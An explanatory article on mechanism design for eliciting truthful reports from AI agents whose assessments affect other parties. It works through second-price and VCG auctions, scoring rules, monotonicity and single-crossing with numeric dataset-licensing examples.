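# Truthful elicitation of AI-generated assessments that affect other parties

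## Private assessments, values and honest reports

Truthful elicitation is the problem of writing rules under which someone who holds private information does best by reporting it honestly. It belongs to mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that looks for rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome, such as a contract going to the right party or a forecast reflecting what the forecaster believes. AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or a firm, increasingly supply the assessments these rules use, such as how good a dataset is, how likely an answer is to be right, or how a user will respond to an offer. These assessments often matter to parties other than the one whose agent made them, and in those cases the usual payment rules no longer make honest reporting the best strategy.

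In a constructed example, two firms, A and B, want the same dataset, which the seller will license to only one of them. Each firm buys through an AI agent. Only A's agent has tested the data and knows their quality, a number s between 0 and 3. In version 1, the dataset is worth 3s to A and 2s + 2 to B, because A's product depends more heavily on quality, while B gets a benefit of 2 even if s is 0. Version 2 swaps the two functions, so the dataset is worth 2s + 2 to A and 3s to B, and quality now affects its value less for A, the firm with the test results, than for B.

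| | Value to A at s = 1 | Value to B at s = 1 | Value to A at s = 3 | Value to B at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: v_A = 3s, v_B = 2s + 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Version 2: v_A = 2s + 2, v_B = 3s | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

In both versions, the dataset is worth 6 to each firm when its quality s is 2. In version 1, the licence is most valuable with B when s is below 2 and with A when s is above 2. In version 2, the reverse is true. To find out whether s is above or below 2, the seller has to ask A's agent, which works for A.

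### Signals, reports and utility

In the standard notation each agent i has a signal s_i, the private information or assessment it holds. In the dataset case s is A's signal, and B has none. The agent submits a report r_i, which may or may not equal s_i. A value function v_i(s) gives what the item is worth to agent i in light of all the signals, s = (s_1, …, s_n). An allocation rule turns reports into a decision: x_i(r) is the probability that agent i gets the item. A payment rule p_i(r) sets what agent i owes. The allocation rule and the payment rule together make up the mechanism, and an agent's utility is the value it receives minus its payment:

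u_i = x_i(r) · v_i(s) − p_i(r)

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) write the model this way in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*. The item's value depends on the true signals, even though the reports determine who gets it and at what price. Suppose that in version 1 the quality is 3 and A gets the dataset for 5. A's utility is 9 − 5 = 4. If A's agent had reported a quality of 1 and A had still got the dataset for 5, the utility would again be 4, because a false report does not make the data any worse. An agent can therefore gain from lying only if the lie changes the allocation or the payment.

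The theory treats an agent and its firm as one party, so the agent picks the report that gives the firm the highest utility. Whether language models behave this way is an empirical question.

A report is honest if it matches the assessment the agent holds (r_i = s_i), even if that assessment is wrong. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values*, describe a setting in which each signal is a true common value plus random noise, and the value function is the item's expected worth given all the signals. If A's agent tested an unrepresentative sample and arrived at 2.6 when the true quality was 2.0, reporting 2.6 would be honest, and reporting 2.0 would be a lie even though it is the correct figure. Payment rules can remove a motive for misreporting, but they can't correct a bad test. For an AI agent, the definition also requires a way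 to distinguish the assessment it holds from the report it makes, such as checking the estimate it gives when nothing depends on the answer.

### From private to interdependent values

Values are private when each agent's value depends only on what that agent knows. They are interdependent when an agent's value also depends on other agents' signals. The interdependent model grew out of work on bidding for things whose worth nobody knows for certain, with oil leases as the standard example. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, describes several companies bidding for the right to drill in an unexplored area. Each hires an expert to run seismic tests, and each would revise its own estimate if it saw a competitor's results.

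The committee credits Wilson with the first steps. Wilson (1969), in *Competitive Bidding with Disparate Information*, considered two parties who submit sealed bids for a prize of unknown worth. They start from the same beliefs, and each then makes a private observation that bears on the true worth. In his worked example, with normally distributed errors, each party bids its own estimate minus a fixed margin. The margin is so large that, by the bidder's own reckoning, the prize has only about a 4% chance of being worth less than the bid. This caution is partly a response to what economists call the winner's curse. The party with the higher estimate wins, so the winner learns that the other party's estimate was lower, and the higher of two noisy estimates is more likely than not to be too high.

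Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, then built the general model that the field still uses. It ranges from private values to pure common values, where the item is worth the same to everyone and only the estimates differ. Mineral rights are roughly a case of common values, but most items fall somewhere in between. Milgrom and Weber give the example of a painting, where treating bidders' values as private means assuming that nobody will resell it at an unknown price, cares whether others admire it, or doubts that it is genuine.

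The formula v_i(s) = s_i + β · (the sum of the other agents' signals), with β between 0 and 1, covers much of this range. If two bidders' own appreciation of the painting is 10 and 6, and β is 0.5 because resale matters somewhat, their values are 13 and 11. Values are private when β = 0, and both bidders value the painting at 16 when β = 1. Private values may still be correlated. If one firm's high value makes it likely that another firm's value is high too, each firm can learn something about its rivals from its own signal. Values remain private as long as no firm would change its mind about its own value on hearing the others' signals.

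The dataset case resembles an oil lease example from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, which Eden and colleagues reproduce. Two firms want to drill on the same tract, and only firm 1 has tested it. Oil sells at 4 a unit. Firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 for each unit, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 for each unit. If the test shows s units of oil, the tract is worth 2s − 1 to firm 1 and 3s − 2 to firm 2, so the firm without the information gains more from good news. Version 2 of the dataset case has the same structure. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) gives a more everyday example, in which a house buyer may change her estimate of what the house is worth to her after seeing an inspection report that another buyer paid for.

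All this work makes the strong assumption that the value functions are public and only the signals are private. In the dataset case, everyone, including the seller, knows that A's value in version 1 is 3s, but only A's agent knows s. This lets the mechanism calculate what the dataset is worth to each firm from a report about its quality. The assumption is more plausible for an oil company, whose costs an outsider can estimate, than for a firm with an unannounced product. Some economists have relaxed it by assuming that the bidders know one another's value functions but the seller does not, and more recent work allows each bidder's value function to be private too. The problem is harder when an agent has private information about its firm's interests as well as the facts.

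The signal is also a single number. Milgrom and Weber point out that this is a substantive restriction, because the number has to summarize everything the agent knows about the item's value to it and about what the others have learned. One number cannot always summarize a test report on a dataset, with its separate findings on errors, coverage and duplicates.

### Second-price auctions and the VCG payment

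In a second-price auction with private values, bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the example of a bidder who bids 10 against a best rival bid of 8, and so wins and pays 8. Sellers have used this auction for centuries, for collectibles among other things, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey showed why bidders do best to bid honestly in it.

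Suppose a firm values a dataset at 10, and this value does not depend on what anyone else knows. The table gives the firm's utility from three possible bids when the best rival bid is 8 and when it is 12.

| Firm's bid | Best rival bid is 8 | Best rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | loses: 0 | loses: 0 |
| 10 (honest) | wins, pays 8: 2 | loses: 0 |
| 13 | wins, pays 8: 2 | wins, pays 12: −2 |

Bidding 7 misses a gain in the first column, and bidding 13 causes a loss in the second. The honest bid never does worse than either, whatever the rivals bid. The firm's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, and an honest bid wins exactly when the price is below the firm's value. In an ordinary first-price auction, by contrast, a firm that bids its value of 10 pays 10 when it wins and gains nothing, so it has to bid lower and guess by how much.

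The VCG payment, which carries the initials of Vickrey and of the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, extends the idea to any number of items. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its participation causes to the others:

payment of agent i = (the most the others could get if i were absent) − (what the others get with i present)

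Suppose firms A and B are bidding for two datasets, X and Y. Firm A values X at 6, Y at 3 and the pair at 8; firm B values X at 5, Y at 4 and the pair at 7. The best allocation gives X to A and Y to B, for a total value of 10. Without A, firm B would have taken both datasets and got 7; with A there it gets 4, so A pays the difference of 3. Without B, firm A would have got 8; with B there it gets 6, so B pays 2. For a single item, the same formula makes the winner pay the second-highest bid.

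Substituting the payment into the utility formula shows why honesty is best. Agent i's utility becomes its own true value plus the others' reported values, minus the most the others could get without it. Agent i's report cannot change that last term, so the agent does best when the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two. An honest report makes the mechanism do that. Ausubel and Milgrom also describe a result showing that, under weak conditions, this is the only mechanism with direct reports of values that makes honesty best whatever the others report, always picks the best allocation, and neither charges nor pays losers.

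The guarantee covers only one agent acting alone. In one of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, a bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licences, and two others each value a single licence at just $0.5 billion. If both small bidders claim to value a licence at $2 billion, they win one each and pay nothing. The proof also assumes that the others' reported values don't change when agent i changes its report. With interdependent values they do change, which is why the second-price auction fails in that setting.

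### Three strengths of truthfulness

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy if it is best for an agent whatever the others report. A mechanism is truthful ex post if honest reporting is best whatever signals the others have, provided they report them honestly. It is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense if honest reporting is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' signals and provided the others report honestly. Each condition implies the next.

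With private values, dominance and ex post truthfulness coincide. If firm B's value has no bearing on A's, A has no reason to care whether B's bid of 8 is honest. With interdependent values, A does have a reason to care, as an example from Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen shows. Two agents each have a signal of 0 or 1, and an item is worth s_1 · s_2 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. To earn any money, a deterministic mechanism has to charge agent 1 when both agents report 1. Suppose agent 1's signal is 1 and agent 2's is 0, but agent 2 reports 1. If agent 1 reports honestly, it pays for a worthless item, so it would do better to report 0. This happens at any positive price, so research on interdependent values mostly aims at ex post truthfulness instead of dominance.

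Settling for Bayes-Nash truthfulness instead of ex post truthfulness is also a real loss. Suppose a rival's signal is equally likely to be high or low. Honesty earns an agent 4 if the signal is high and −1 if it is low, while a particular lie earns 1 either way. Honesty averages 1.5, so it is best for an agent that knows only the odds, but an agent that learns the signal is low will lie. Under ex post truthfulness, no agent regrets an honest report even after all the signals become public, and no agent needs to know how likely the various signals are. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen note that some of this extra robustness is lost when the value function is itself an expectation over an uncertain quantity, such as the amount of oil in the ground, because an agent then needs to know the odds to work out its own value.

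Papers in this field usually also impose a participation condition. If all agents report honestly, no agent may ever end up with negative utility, because an agent that did would have preferred not to take part.

### The approximation ratio

Sometimes no truthful mechanism can always pick the best allocation. The approximation ratio measures how far a mechanism falls short. It is the best achievable total value divided by the total value the mechanism achieves, taken at the signals where this ratio is largest. A ratio of 1 means the mechanism always achieves the best total value.

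Three simple rules for version 1 of the dataset case illustrate the ratio. None of them uses a report, so the seller has no reason to lie. Always licensing to B gives the best outcome for every quality up to 2. Its worst case is s = 3, where B gets 8 and A would have got 9, so the ratio is 9/8. Always licensing to A has no finite ratio, because at s = 0 the dataset is worth nothing to A and 2 to B. A coin flip also does worst at s = 0, where it yields 1 on average against a possible 2, for a ratio of 2. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) defines the ratio for rules that involve chance in this way, averaging over the coin flips but taking the worst case over signals.

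A worst-case measure needs no assumption about which qualities are common, but it can rate a rule poorly because of a rare case. Its results also differ depending on whether the aim is to maximize value or minimize cost. Choosing between two buyers with a fair coin always secures at least half the best value on average, but there is no similar limit on the extra cost of choosing between two contractors this way. Loiseau and colleagues give the example of costs of 1 and 10, where a coin flip costs 5.5 on average and the best choice costs 1. If the higher cost is raised to 1,000, the average is 500.5.

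### Proper scoring rules

An auction draws out an assessment through its effect on who gets what. If the assessment is a probability, and the event in question will later either happen or not, a buyer of forecasts can pay for the forecast directly. A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states its true belief. The best-known one goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 proposed judging weather forecasts by their squared error. As a reward, the Brier score for a stated probability q is

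1 − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose an AI agent believes with probability 0.7 that an answer is correct, and its score is 1 minus the squared error of the probability it states. If it states 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when the answer is correct and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when it is not, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or 0.19, which averages 0.75. In general, a forecaster that believes p and states q expects 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, so the expected score is highest when q = p. If the error were not squared, the agent would earn q when the answer was correct and 1 − q when it was not. It would then average 0.58 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for stating 1, so the rule would reward it for overstating its confidence.

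However, the penalty for a small distortion is very small. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 lowers the score by 0.0025 on average. The rule therefore ensures full honesty only if the forecaster gains nothing else from its forecast. If the agent's firm also gains 0.2 · q because people act on a confident forecast, the agent's best report is p + 0.1, so it would report 0.8 instead of 0.7. Multiplying the score by ten would reduce the exaggeration to 0.01.

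## Why a report that changes others' values gives a reason to lie

In an auction with interdependent values, an agent whose signal affects its rivals' values can gain from a false report. The seller uses A's report to work out what the dataset is worth to B, and B's value affects whether A wins and how much A pays. A false report can therefore win A a licence that should have gone to B, or lower the price A pays for a licence it would have won anyway.

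### Two ways to exploit a second-price auction

Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction in the most obvious way. It asks A's agent for the quality, computes both firms' values from the answer, licenses the dataset to the firm with the higher value and charges it the other firm's value. The true quality is 3. The table shows what A gains from four possible reports.

| A's report | Version 1 (3s to A, 2s + 2 to B) | Version 2 (2s + 2 to A, 3s to B) |
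|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | wins, pays 8: 1 | loses: 0 |
| 2.1 | wins, pays 6.2: 2.8 | loses: 0 |
| 1 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 3: 5 |
| 0 | loses: 0 | wins, pays 0: 8 |

In version 2, A lies to win. If A honestly reports the quality as 3, the computed values are 8 for A and 9 for B, so B gets the dataset. If A reports 1, the computed values are 4 and 3, so A wins and pays 3. The data are still worth 8 to A, so A gains 5. Reporting 0 is even better for A, because the seller then believes the data are worthless to B and gives them to A for free.

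In version 1, A would win with an honest report but has a reason to lie to lower the price. The honest report makes B's computed value for the data 8, and A pays that amount. If A reports just above 2 instead, it still wins, but B's computed value and the price both fall to about 6. A's gain rises from 1 to nearly 3.

Neither lie would help a bidder with private values. Eden and colleagues point out that when values are interdependent, an agent who honestly reports good news can raise a rival's value, which makes the rival more likely to win and the agent less likely.

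An agent can gain by lying about information that does not affect its own valuation. In an example from Loiseau and colleagues, Alice and Bob both want a house in the countryside. It is worth 100 to Alice if it is in good condition and 1 if it is not. Bob plans to rebuild it entirely, so it is worth 10 to him either way, but only he knows its condition. If the house is in good condition and Bob says so, Alice buys it for 10. If he instead reports that it is in bad condition, he buys it for 1 and gains 9. Bob has the same incentive to lie if he and Alice are contractors competing to renovate the house. Alice's cost is 1 if the house is in good condition and 100 if it is not, while Bob's cost is always 10. In a reverse second-price auction, the contractor with the lowest cost gets the job and is paid the second-lowest cost, so Bob can report that a house in good condition is in bad condition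 and collect 100 for work that costs him 10.

The seller can fix the price problem in version 1 by charging A what the dataset would be worth to A at the lowest quality at which A still wins, rather than what it would be worth to B at the reported quality. That lowest quality, called the critical signal, is 2, where the dataset is worth 6 to A. A therefore pays 6 for any winning report. If the true quality is 3, A gains 3 by reporting it, and no other report would gain it more. If the true quality is 1, winning would mean paying 6 for data worth 3, so A prefers to lose. This fix doesn't work in version 2, where A wins with low reports instead of high ones.

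### Why honesty is rarely a dominant strategy

So far only A's agent has had a reason to lie, but its report can also hurt B. In version 2, suppose the quality is 1, so that the dataset is worth 4 to A and 3 to B. If A's agent reports 3, the seller computes values of 8 and 9, gives B the licence and charges it 8, which is 5 more than the dataset is worth to B. A earns nothing, whereas an honest report would have earned it 1. B has no signal in this example, so it can protect itself only by staying out of the auction. If B had a signal too, it could have avoided the loss by reporting a lower one, so honesty would not have been a dominant strategy for it.

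Critical-signal pricing doesn't solve this problem. In the previous section's painting example, two bidders each value the painting at their own signal plus half of the other's. The bidder who reports the higher signal wins and pays what the painting would be worth to them if both signals equaled the rival's report. Suppose bidder 1's signal is 10 and bidder 2's is 20, but bidder 2 reports 11. The painting is worth 10 + 0.5 · 20 = 20 to bidder 1, who would lose the auction by reporting honestly. If bidder 1 knows bidder 2's true signal, they can report 12, win at a price of 1.5 · 11 = 16.5 and gain 3.5. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out that one bidder's under-reporting can make another's over-reporting profitable in this way.

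Honesty can be a dominant strategy in more cases than Eden and colleagues suggest when they dismiss dominant strategies in this setting "except perhaps in degenerate situations". *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) works out exactly when payments can make honesty dominant. In its leading example, two bidders have signals on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1 with K steps, and each bidder's value is its own signal plus β times the other's. Payments can make honesty dominant under any monotone allocation rule if βK is at most 1. If βK is above 1, they can do so only under rules in which a bidder's chance of winning does not depend on its own report.

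One price has to work for every signal the rival might really have. Let K be 4, so that neighbouring signals are 0.25 apart. If β is 0.2, a bidder with a signal of 0.5 values the item at between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the rival's signal, and a bidder with a signal of 0.75 values it at between 0.75 and 0.95. At a price of 0.72, the second bidder always wants to buy and the first never does, whatever the rival knows or reports. If β is 0.4, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.75 to 1.15. These overlap, so there is no price that the second bidder would always accept and the first would always refuse. The mechanism must then treat the two signals alike. Since each signal's range overlaps with its neighbour's in the same way, it must treat all signals alike.

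On a continuous scale, the possible signals are so close together that any fixed amount of interdependence produces overlaps. Asking for a coarse report, such as a rating from one to five, doesn't prevent these overlaps if the agents' underlying assessments still vary continuously, because the overlaps depend on the spacing of the signals. Feng and Wu's exceptions are useful where the information comes in a few widely separated grades and rivals' information matters little. Elsewhere, ex post truthfulness is the strongest practical aim. In the same example, the best allocation is compatible with ex post truthfulness for any β up to 1, but with dominance only for β up to 1/K.

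### Why no payments work in version 2

Settling for ex post truthfulness doesn't rescue the best allocation in version 2, however cleverly the seller chooses the payments. The best allocation gives the dataset to A when s = 1 and to B when s = 3. Let A pay p when it wins at s = 1, and let it receive t when it loses at s = 3. Either amount may be negative. Honesty then requires two things:

at s = 3: t ≥ 8 − p

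at s = 1: 4 − p ≥ t

The first line requires losing honestly and taking t to be at least as good for A as claiming a quality of 1 and getting data worth 8. The second requires winning data worth 4 to be at least as good as claiming a quality of 3 and taking t. Together they require 4 − p ≥ 8 − p, or 4 ≥ 8. Both payments cancel out, so no choice of p and t can satisfy both conditions. The seller can pay A to give up the data when they are good, but the same payment is even more attractive to A when they are bad.

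Dasgupta and Maskin (2000) made this argument in *Efficient Auctions* for their oil example, in which the firm that tested the tract should drill if the reserve is small and the other firm should drill if it is large. They attribute the problem to a conflict between the testing firm's interest and overall efficiency. A larger reserve makes the rights more valuable to the testing firm, but it also makes it more likely that the competitor should get them.

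The proof relies on Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that only the winning driller can find out how much oil there was. If the seller of a dataset could check its quality afterwards, A's payment could depend on the result of that check as well as on the report. The two inequalities would then no longer share the same p and t, so the proof would not apply.

The other limit applies when rivals' signals are correlated with A's. The seller can then use the rivals' reports as a partial check on A's, and Dasgupta and Maskin note that a method due to the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean can reach the best allocation even in cases like version 2. This doesn't contradict the proof, because honesty is then best only on average over the rivals' signals. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen list the usual complaints about the method: bidders may regret having taken part, the seller may have to collect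 large payments from them anyway, and everyone has to know how the signals are distributed.

The proof also does not show how much value the seller must give up. In version 2, the rule of always licensing to A is truthful because it ignores the report, and it yields at least eight-ninths of the best value.

### The monotonicity theorem

The same two inequalities show which allocation rules payments can make truthful. Hold the other agents' signals fixed and take any two signals of agent i, a good one at which the item is worth v_high to it and a bad one at which the item is worth v_low. Let x_high and x_low be its chances of winning when it reports them, and p_high and p_low its payments. Honesty requires

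x_high · v_high − p_high ≥ x_low · v_high − p_low

x_low · v_low − p_low ≥ x_high · v_low − p_high

Adding the two lines removes the payments and leaves

(x_high − x_low) · (v_high − v_low) ≥ 0

Since v_high is above v_low, x_high can't be below x_low. The allocation rule must be monotone, meaning that an agent's chance of winning never falls when a change in its signal raises its own value. In version 2, A's chance falls from 1 to 0 as its value rises from 4 to 8.

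Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also prove the converse, so an allocation rule can be made truthful ex post exactly when it is monotone. The economist Roger Myerson had proved the corresponding result for private values in 1981. His proof needs an agent's chance of winning and its expected payment to depend only on its report, not on its true signal. This requirement fails when an agent averages over rivals' signals that are correlated with its own, because its true signal then affects what it expects its rivals to report. Ex post truthfulness removes the averaging because it has to hold for each combination of rivals' signals separately. Once a combination is fixed, the agent's chance of winning and its payment depend only on its report.

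The converse needs a payment rule. For a finite list of signals, it is

p_i = Σ [x_i(t) − x_i(t⁻)] · v_i(t)

Here t runs over the signals up to the reported one, t⁻ is the signal just before t, and the others' reports stay fixed. When t is the lowest signal, x_i(t⁻) is 0. The price of each increase in the chance of winning is the agent's value at the signal where the increase occurs.

Suppose that quality in version 1 is always a whole number, and that the seller gives A the dataset with probability 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1 when A reports a quality of 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The dataset is worth 3 to A at a quality of 1, so the first 0.2 of probability costs A 0.2 · 3 = 0.6. It is worth 6 at a quality of 2 and 9 at a quality of 3, so the next 0.4 costs 0.4 · 6 = 2.4 and the last 0.4 costs 0.4 · 9 = 3.6.

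| A's report | Chance of winning | Payment | Utility if s = 1 | Utility if s = 2 | Utility if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.6 | −3.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

No report gives A more utility than the honest one in any column. A is in effect buying slices of the chance to win, each at a higher price than the last, and its report decides only where it stops. Its utility is the sum, over the slices it buys, of the slice's size times the difference between A's true value for the item and the slice's price. If A reports honestly, it buys every slice priced at or below its true value and no others. If it reports too low, it misses slices that would have raised its utility or left it unchanged. If it reports too high, it buys extra slices at a loss. Because an honest agent never buys a slice at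 a loss, its utility is never negative, so the participation condition holds.

The ties in the table arise because A pays exactly its value for the last slice it buys. With a finite list of signals, the seller can break the ties by lowering the price of each slice to a point between the agent's value at the previous signal and its value at the current one. With continuous signals there is no such gap, and Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that the allocation rule fixes each agent's payment, except for an amount that does not depend on that agent's report.

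If the rule involves no chance, there is only one slice, and the winner pays its value at the critical signal. This is the price of 6 that repaired version 1. With private values, this payment is the second-highest bid, because a bidder just starts to win when its value equals the highest rival bid.

The formula also shows what goes wrong when a rule is not monotone. In version 2, the best allocation gives A the dataset at the lowest quality, where it is worth 2 to A, and takes it away at a quality of 2, where it is worth 6. Under the formula, A pays 2 if it wins the dataset and receives 6 − 2 = 4 if it loses it. At s = 3, A gets 4 if it reports truthfully but 8 − 2 = 6 if it reports 1. At s = 1, it gets 4 − 2 = 2 if it reports truthfully but 4 if it reports 3. The formula in effect offers A a payment of 6 to give up the dataset. A prefers the payment when the dataset is worth less than 6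 to it, which is exactly when the best allocation lets A keep it.

When a rule involves chance, this kind of truthfulness holds on average over the seller's random draw. Loiseau and colleagues note that an agent that saw the draw in advance might do better by lying. In the table's example, the seller can remove this risk by drawing the critical quality first (1 with a chance of 0.2, and 2 or 3 with a chance of 0.4 each) and then charging A its value at that quality if it wins. The chances and average payments stay the same, and A has no reason to lie even if it knows the draw. With several agents, such a lottery over truthful rules can't always reproduce a given monotone rule.

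### Assessments that some welcome and others do not

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen assume that a higher signal never lowers anyone's value and always raises the value of the agent that holds it. This suits a quality score, but many assessments don't run from worse to better for everyone. An agent may find out what a collection of text contains, and the finding may raise one buyer's value and lower another's. Loiseau and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, and to contracts where the aim is to keep costs low.

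They rank an agent's signals by its own value instead of by size. If the item is worth strictly more to an agent at one signal than at another, the agent's chance of winning must be at least as high at the first. The payment formula stays the same, but t now runs through the signals in this new order. Both halves of the proof still hold because neither depends on the signals being numbers. According to Loiseau and colleagues, the only earlier work on value functions of this kind gave a condition that guarantees truthfulness but may exclude some rules that payments could make truthful.

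Suppose A's agent has found out whether the dataset consists of legal documents, medical notes or chat logs.

| Contents | Value to A | Value to B, first case | Value to B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Medical notes | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Legal documents | 9 | 3 | 12 |

In the first case, the two firms have opposite tastes, and the best allocation gives A the legal documents and B everything else. A wins only at the signal it values most, so the rule is monotone, and any price between 5 and 9 makes A honest. In the second case, the firms agree about which contents are better, but the difference matters more to B. The best allocation gives B the legal documents and A the rest, so A loses at the signal it values most, and no payments can make it honest. Honest reporting therefore fails here when the same news raises a rival's value more than the reporting agent's, but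 not when the firms disagree about which news is good.

A's ranking may also depend on what others know. If B's agent discovers that the patients have agreed to the use of their notes, the medical notes may become more valuable to A than the legal documents. The seller then has to check monotonicity separately for each of B's possible findings, using A's ranking given that finding.

The condition applies only where one value is strictly higher than the other, so it does not constrain an agent whose own value does not depend on its signal. In the house example, Loiseau and colleagues offer a coin flip as one truthful way to choose between Alice and Bob, but by their own theorem the seller can do better. The seller can give the house to Alice if Bob reports that it is sound and otherwise sell it to Bob for exactly 10. Bob then gains nothing whatever he reports, so honesty is as good for him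 as lying, and the house always goes to the person who values it more.

This solution is fragile. If a sound house were worth 11 to Bob instead of 10, he would gain 1 by reporting it as unsound, and no other price would restore the best allocation. If an unsound house were worth 11 to him and a sound one 10, a price of 10.50 would make honesty strictly better for him. Whether the best allocation is possible therefore depends on whether Bob values a sound house slightly more or slightly less than an unsound one, even though Alice's value varies by 99.

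The signals in the extended theorem are only labels, so a label can stand for a whole test report, with one label for each combination of findings on errors, coverage and duplicates. A single number then no longer has to summarize everything the agent knows, but the best allocation is no easier to reach. Suppose a clean but narrow dataset is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, while a broad one with many errors is worth 6.1 to A and 8 to B. The best allocation gives A the first and B the second, and the difference of 0.1 in A's value is enough to rule it out. Reports with more kinds of findings are likely to produce more pairs like this. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when buyers' information has several dimensions, no auction can in general guarantee the best allocation.

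## Single-crossing: when the best allocation can be reached honestly

For a single item, payments can make an allocation rule truthful ex post exactly when the rule is monotone. The best allocation is monotone in version 1 of the dataset case, where A's test results affect A's own value more than B's, but not in version 2, where they affect B's value more. The condition that holds in version 1 and fails in version 2 is called single-crossing.

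### The condition

Values satisfy single-crossing if each agent's signal moves its own value at least as much as it moves anyone else's. For every agent i, every other agent j and every combination of the other agents' signals,

∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i

With finitely many signals, the change in value from one signal to the next replaces the derivative. In version 1, an extra unit of quality adds 3 to A's value and 2 to B's, so the condition holds. In version 2, it adds 2 to A's value and 3 to B's, so the condition fails. With private values, the right-hand side is zero. In the painting example, where each bidder adds β times the other's signal to its own, the condition holds for every β up to 1.

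Suppose agent i has the highest value and its signal rises. Its value rises at least as much as any rival's, so no rival can overtake it. An agent that wins under the best allocation therefore keeps winning as its signal rises, as monotonicity requires. On a graph with s_i on the horizontal axis, agent i's value crosses each rival's at most once, and from below. The direction matters, although the name "single-crossing" omits it. In version 2 the two lines also cross just once, at s = 2, but A's value starts above B's and ends below it. The argument also requires that there be only one item to win and that each signal be measured on a single scale.

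The condition takes several forms. The inequality above has to hold everywhere, while Dasgupta and Maskin require a strict inequality only where agents i and j tie for the highest value. Suppose the dataset in version 2 were worth 2s + 10 to A instead of 2s + 2. B's value would still rise faster, but A's would be higher at every quality up to 3. The seller could always choose A, and Dasgupta and Maskin's condition would hold because A and B would never tie.

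Dasgupta and Maskin's version is less demanding, but Eden and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that it can fail when a bidder leaves. Suppose a third firm, C, values the dataset in version 2 at 12 whatever its quality. C should always win, so it doesn't matter that A and B tie at 6. If C withdraws, the seller is back in version 2, where the condition fails. Dasgupta and Maskin also show that some condition of this kind is necessary. If theirs fails, there is a distribution of signals for which no auction always reaches the best allocation.

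### The generalised Vickrey auction

Under single-crossing, the seller can reach the best allocation with an auction that extends Vickrey's:

1. Each agent reports its signal.
2. The seller puts the reports into the value functions and computes what the item is worth to each agent.
3. The agent with the highest computed value gets the item.
4. The seller finds the lowest signal with which the winner would still have won, given the other reports. The winner pays what the item would be worth to it at that signal, and the losers pay nothing.

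In version 1, A pays 6, the price worked out earlier, whenever it wins, and it gains nothing by misreporting the quality. B has no signal, so the seller can't set B's price by lowering one, and B pays its full computed value of 2s + 2 when it wins. The seller could charge B less without giving A a reason to lie.

The same steps work when both bidders have signals. In the painting example with β = 0.5 and signals of 10 and 6, the painting is worth 13 to bidder 1 and 11 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 would have won with any signal above 6. At a signal of 6 the painting would be worth 6 + 3 = 9 to bidder 1, so the price is 9.

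An ordinary second-price auction, in which each bidder names a single figure, can still pick the right winner when there are two bidders and the condition holds. With three it can fail. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with these values:

v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 + ¼ s_3

v_2 = s_2 + ¼ s_1 + ½ s_3

v_3 = s_3

Let s_1 and s_2 both be 1. If s_3 is 0.8, the item is worth 1.70 to buyer 1 and 1.65 to buyer 2. If s_3 is 1.2, it is worth 1.80 to buyer 1 and 1.85 to buyer 2. Buyer 3 should lose in both cases, but its signal determines which of the other two should win. In an ordinary auction, buyers 1 and 2 bid without knowing that signal, so their bids can't reflect it. In the generalised auction, buyer 2 wins when s_3 is 1.2. The lowest signal with which it would still have won is 0.9, at which the item would be worth 1.75 to it, so it pays 1.75.

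The seller needs to know every value function to do these calculations. Dasgupta and Maskin consider this too strong an assumption, so they design an auction that avoids it with contingent bids. Each bidder submits a schedule giving its bid for every value the item might have to its rival. In the painting example, bidder 1's signal is 10, so bidder 2's value is bidder 2's signal plus 5. Bidder 1 can therefore infer the rival's signal from the rival's value, and its honest schedule is 7.5 plus half of bidder 2's value. Bidder 2's honest schedule is 4.5 plus half of bidder 1's value. Both schedules hold only when bidder 1's value is 13 and bidder 2's is 11, so bidder 1 wins. It again pays 9, the value for bidder 1 at which bidder 2's schedule gives an equal bid.

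Single-crossing ensures that each schedule rises by less than 1 when the rival's value rises by 1, so at most one pair of values can satisfy both schedules. The seller no longer needs to know anything about the value functions, but each bidder has to know something about the other's.

### Who tests the item and who can use it

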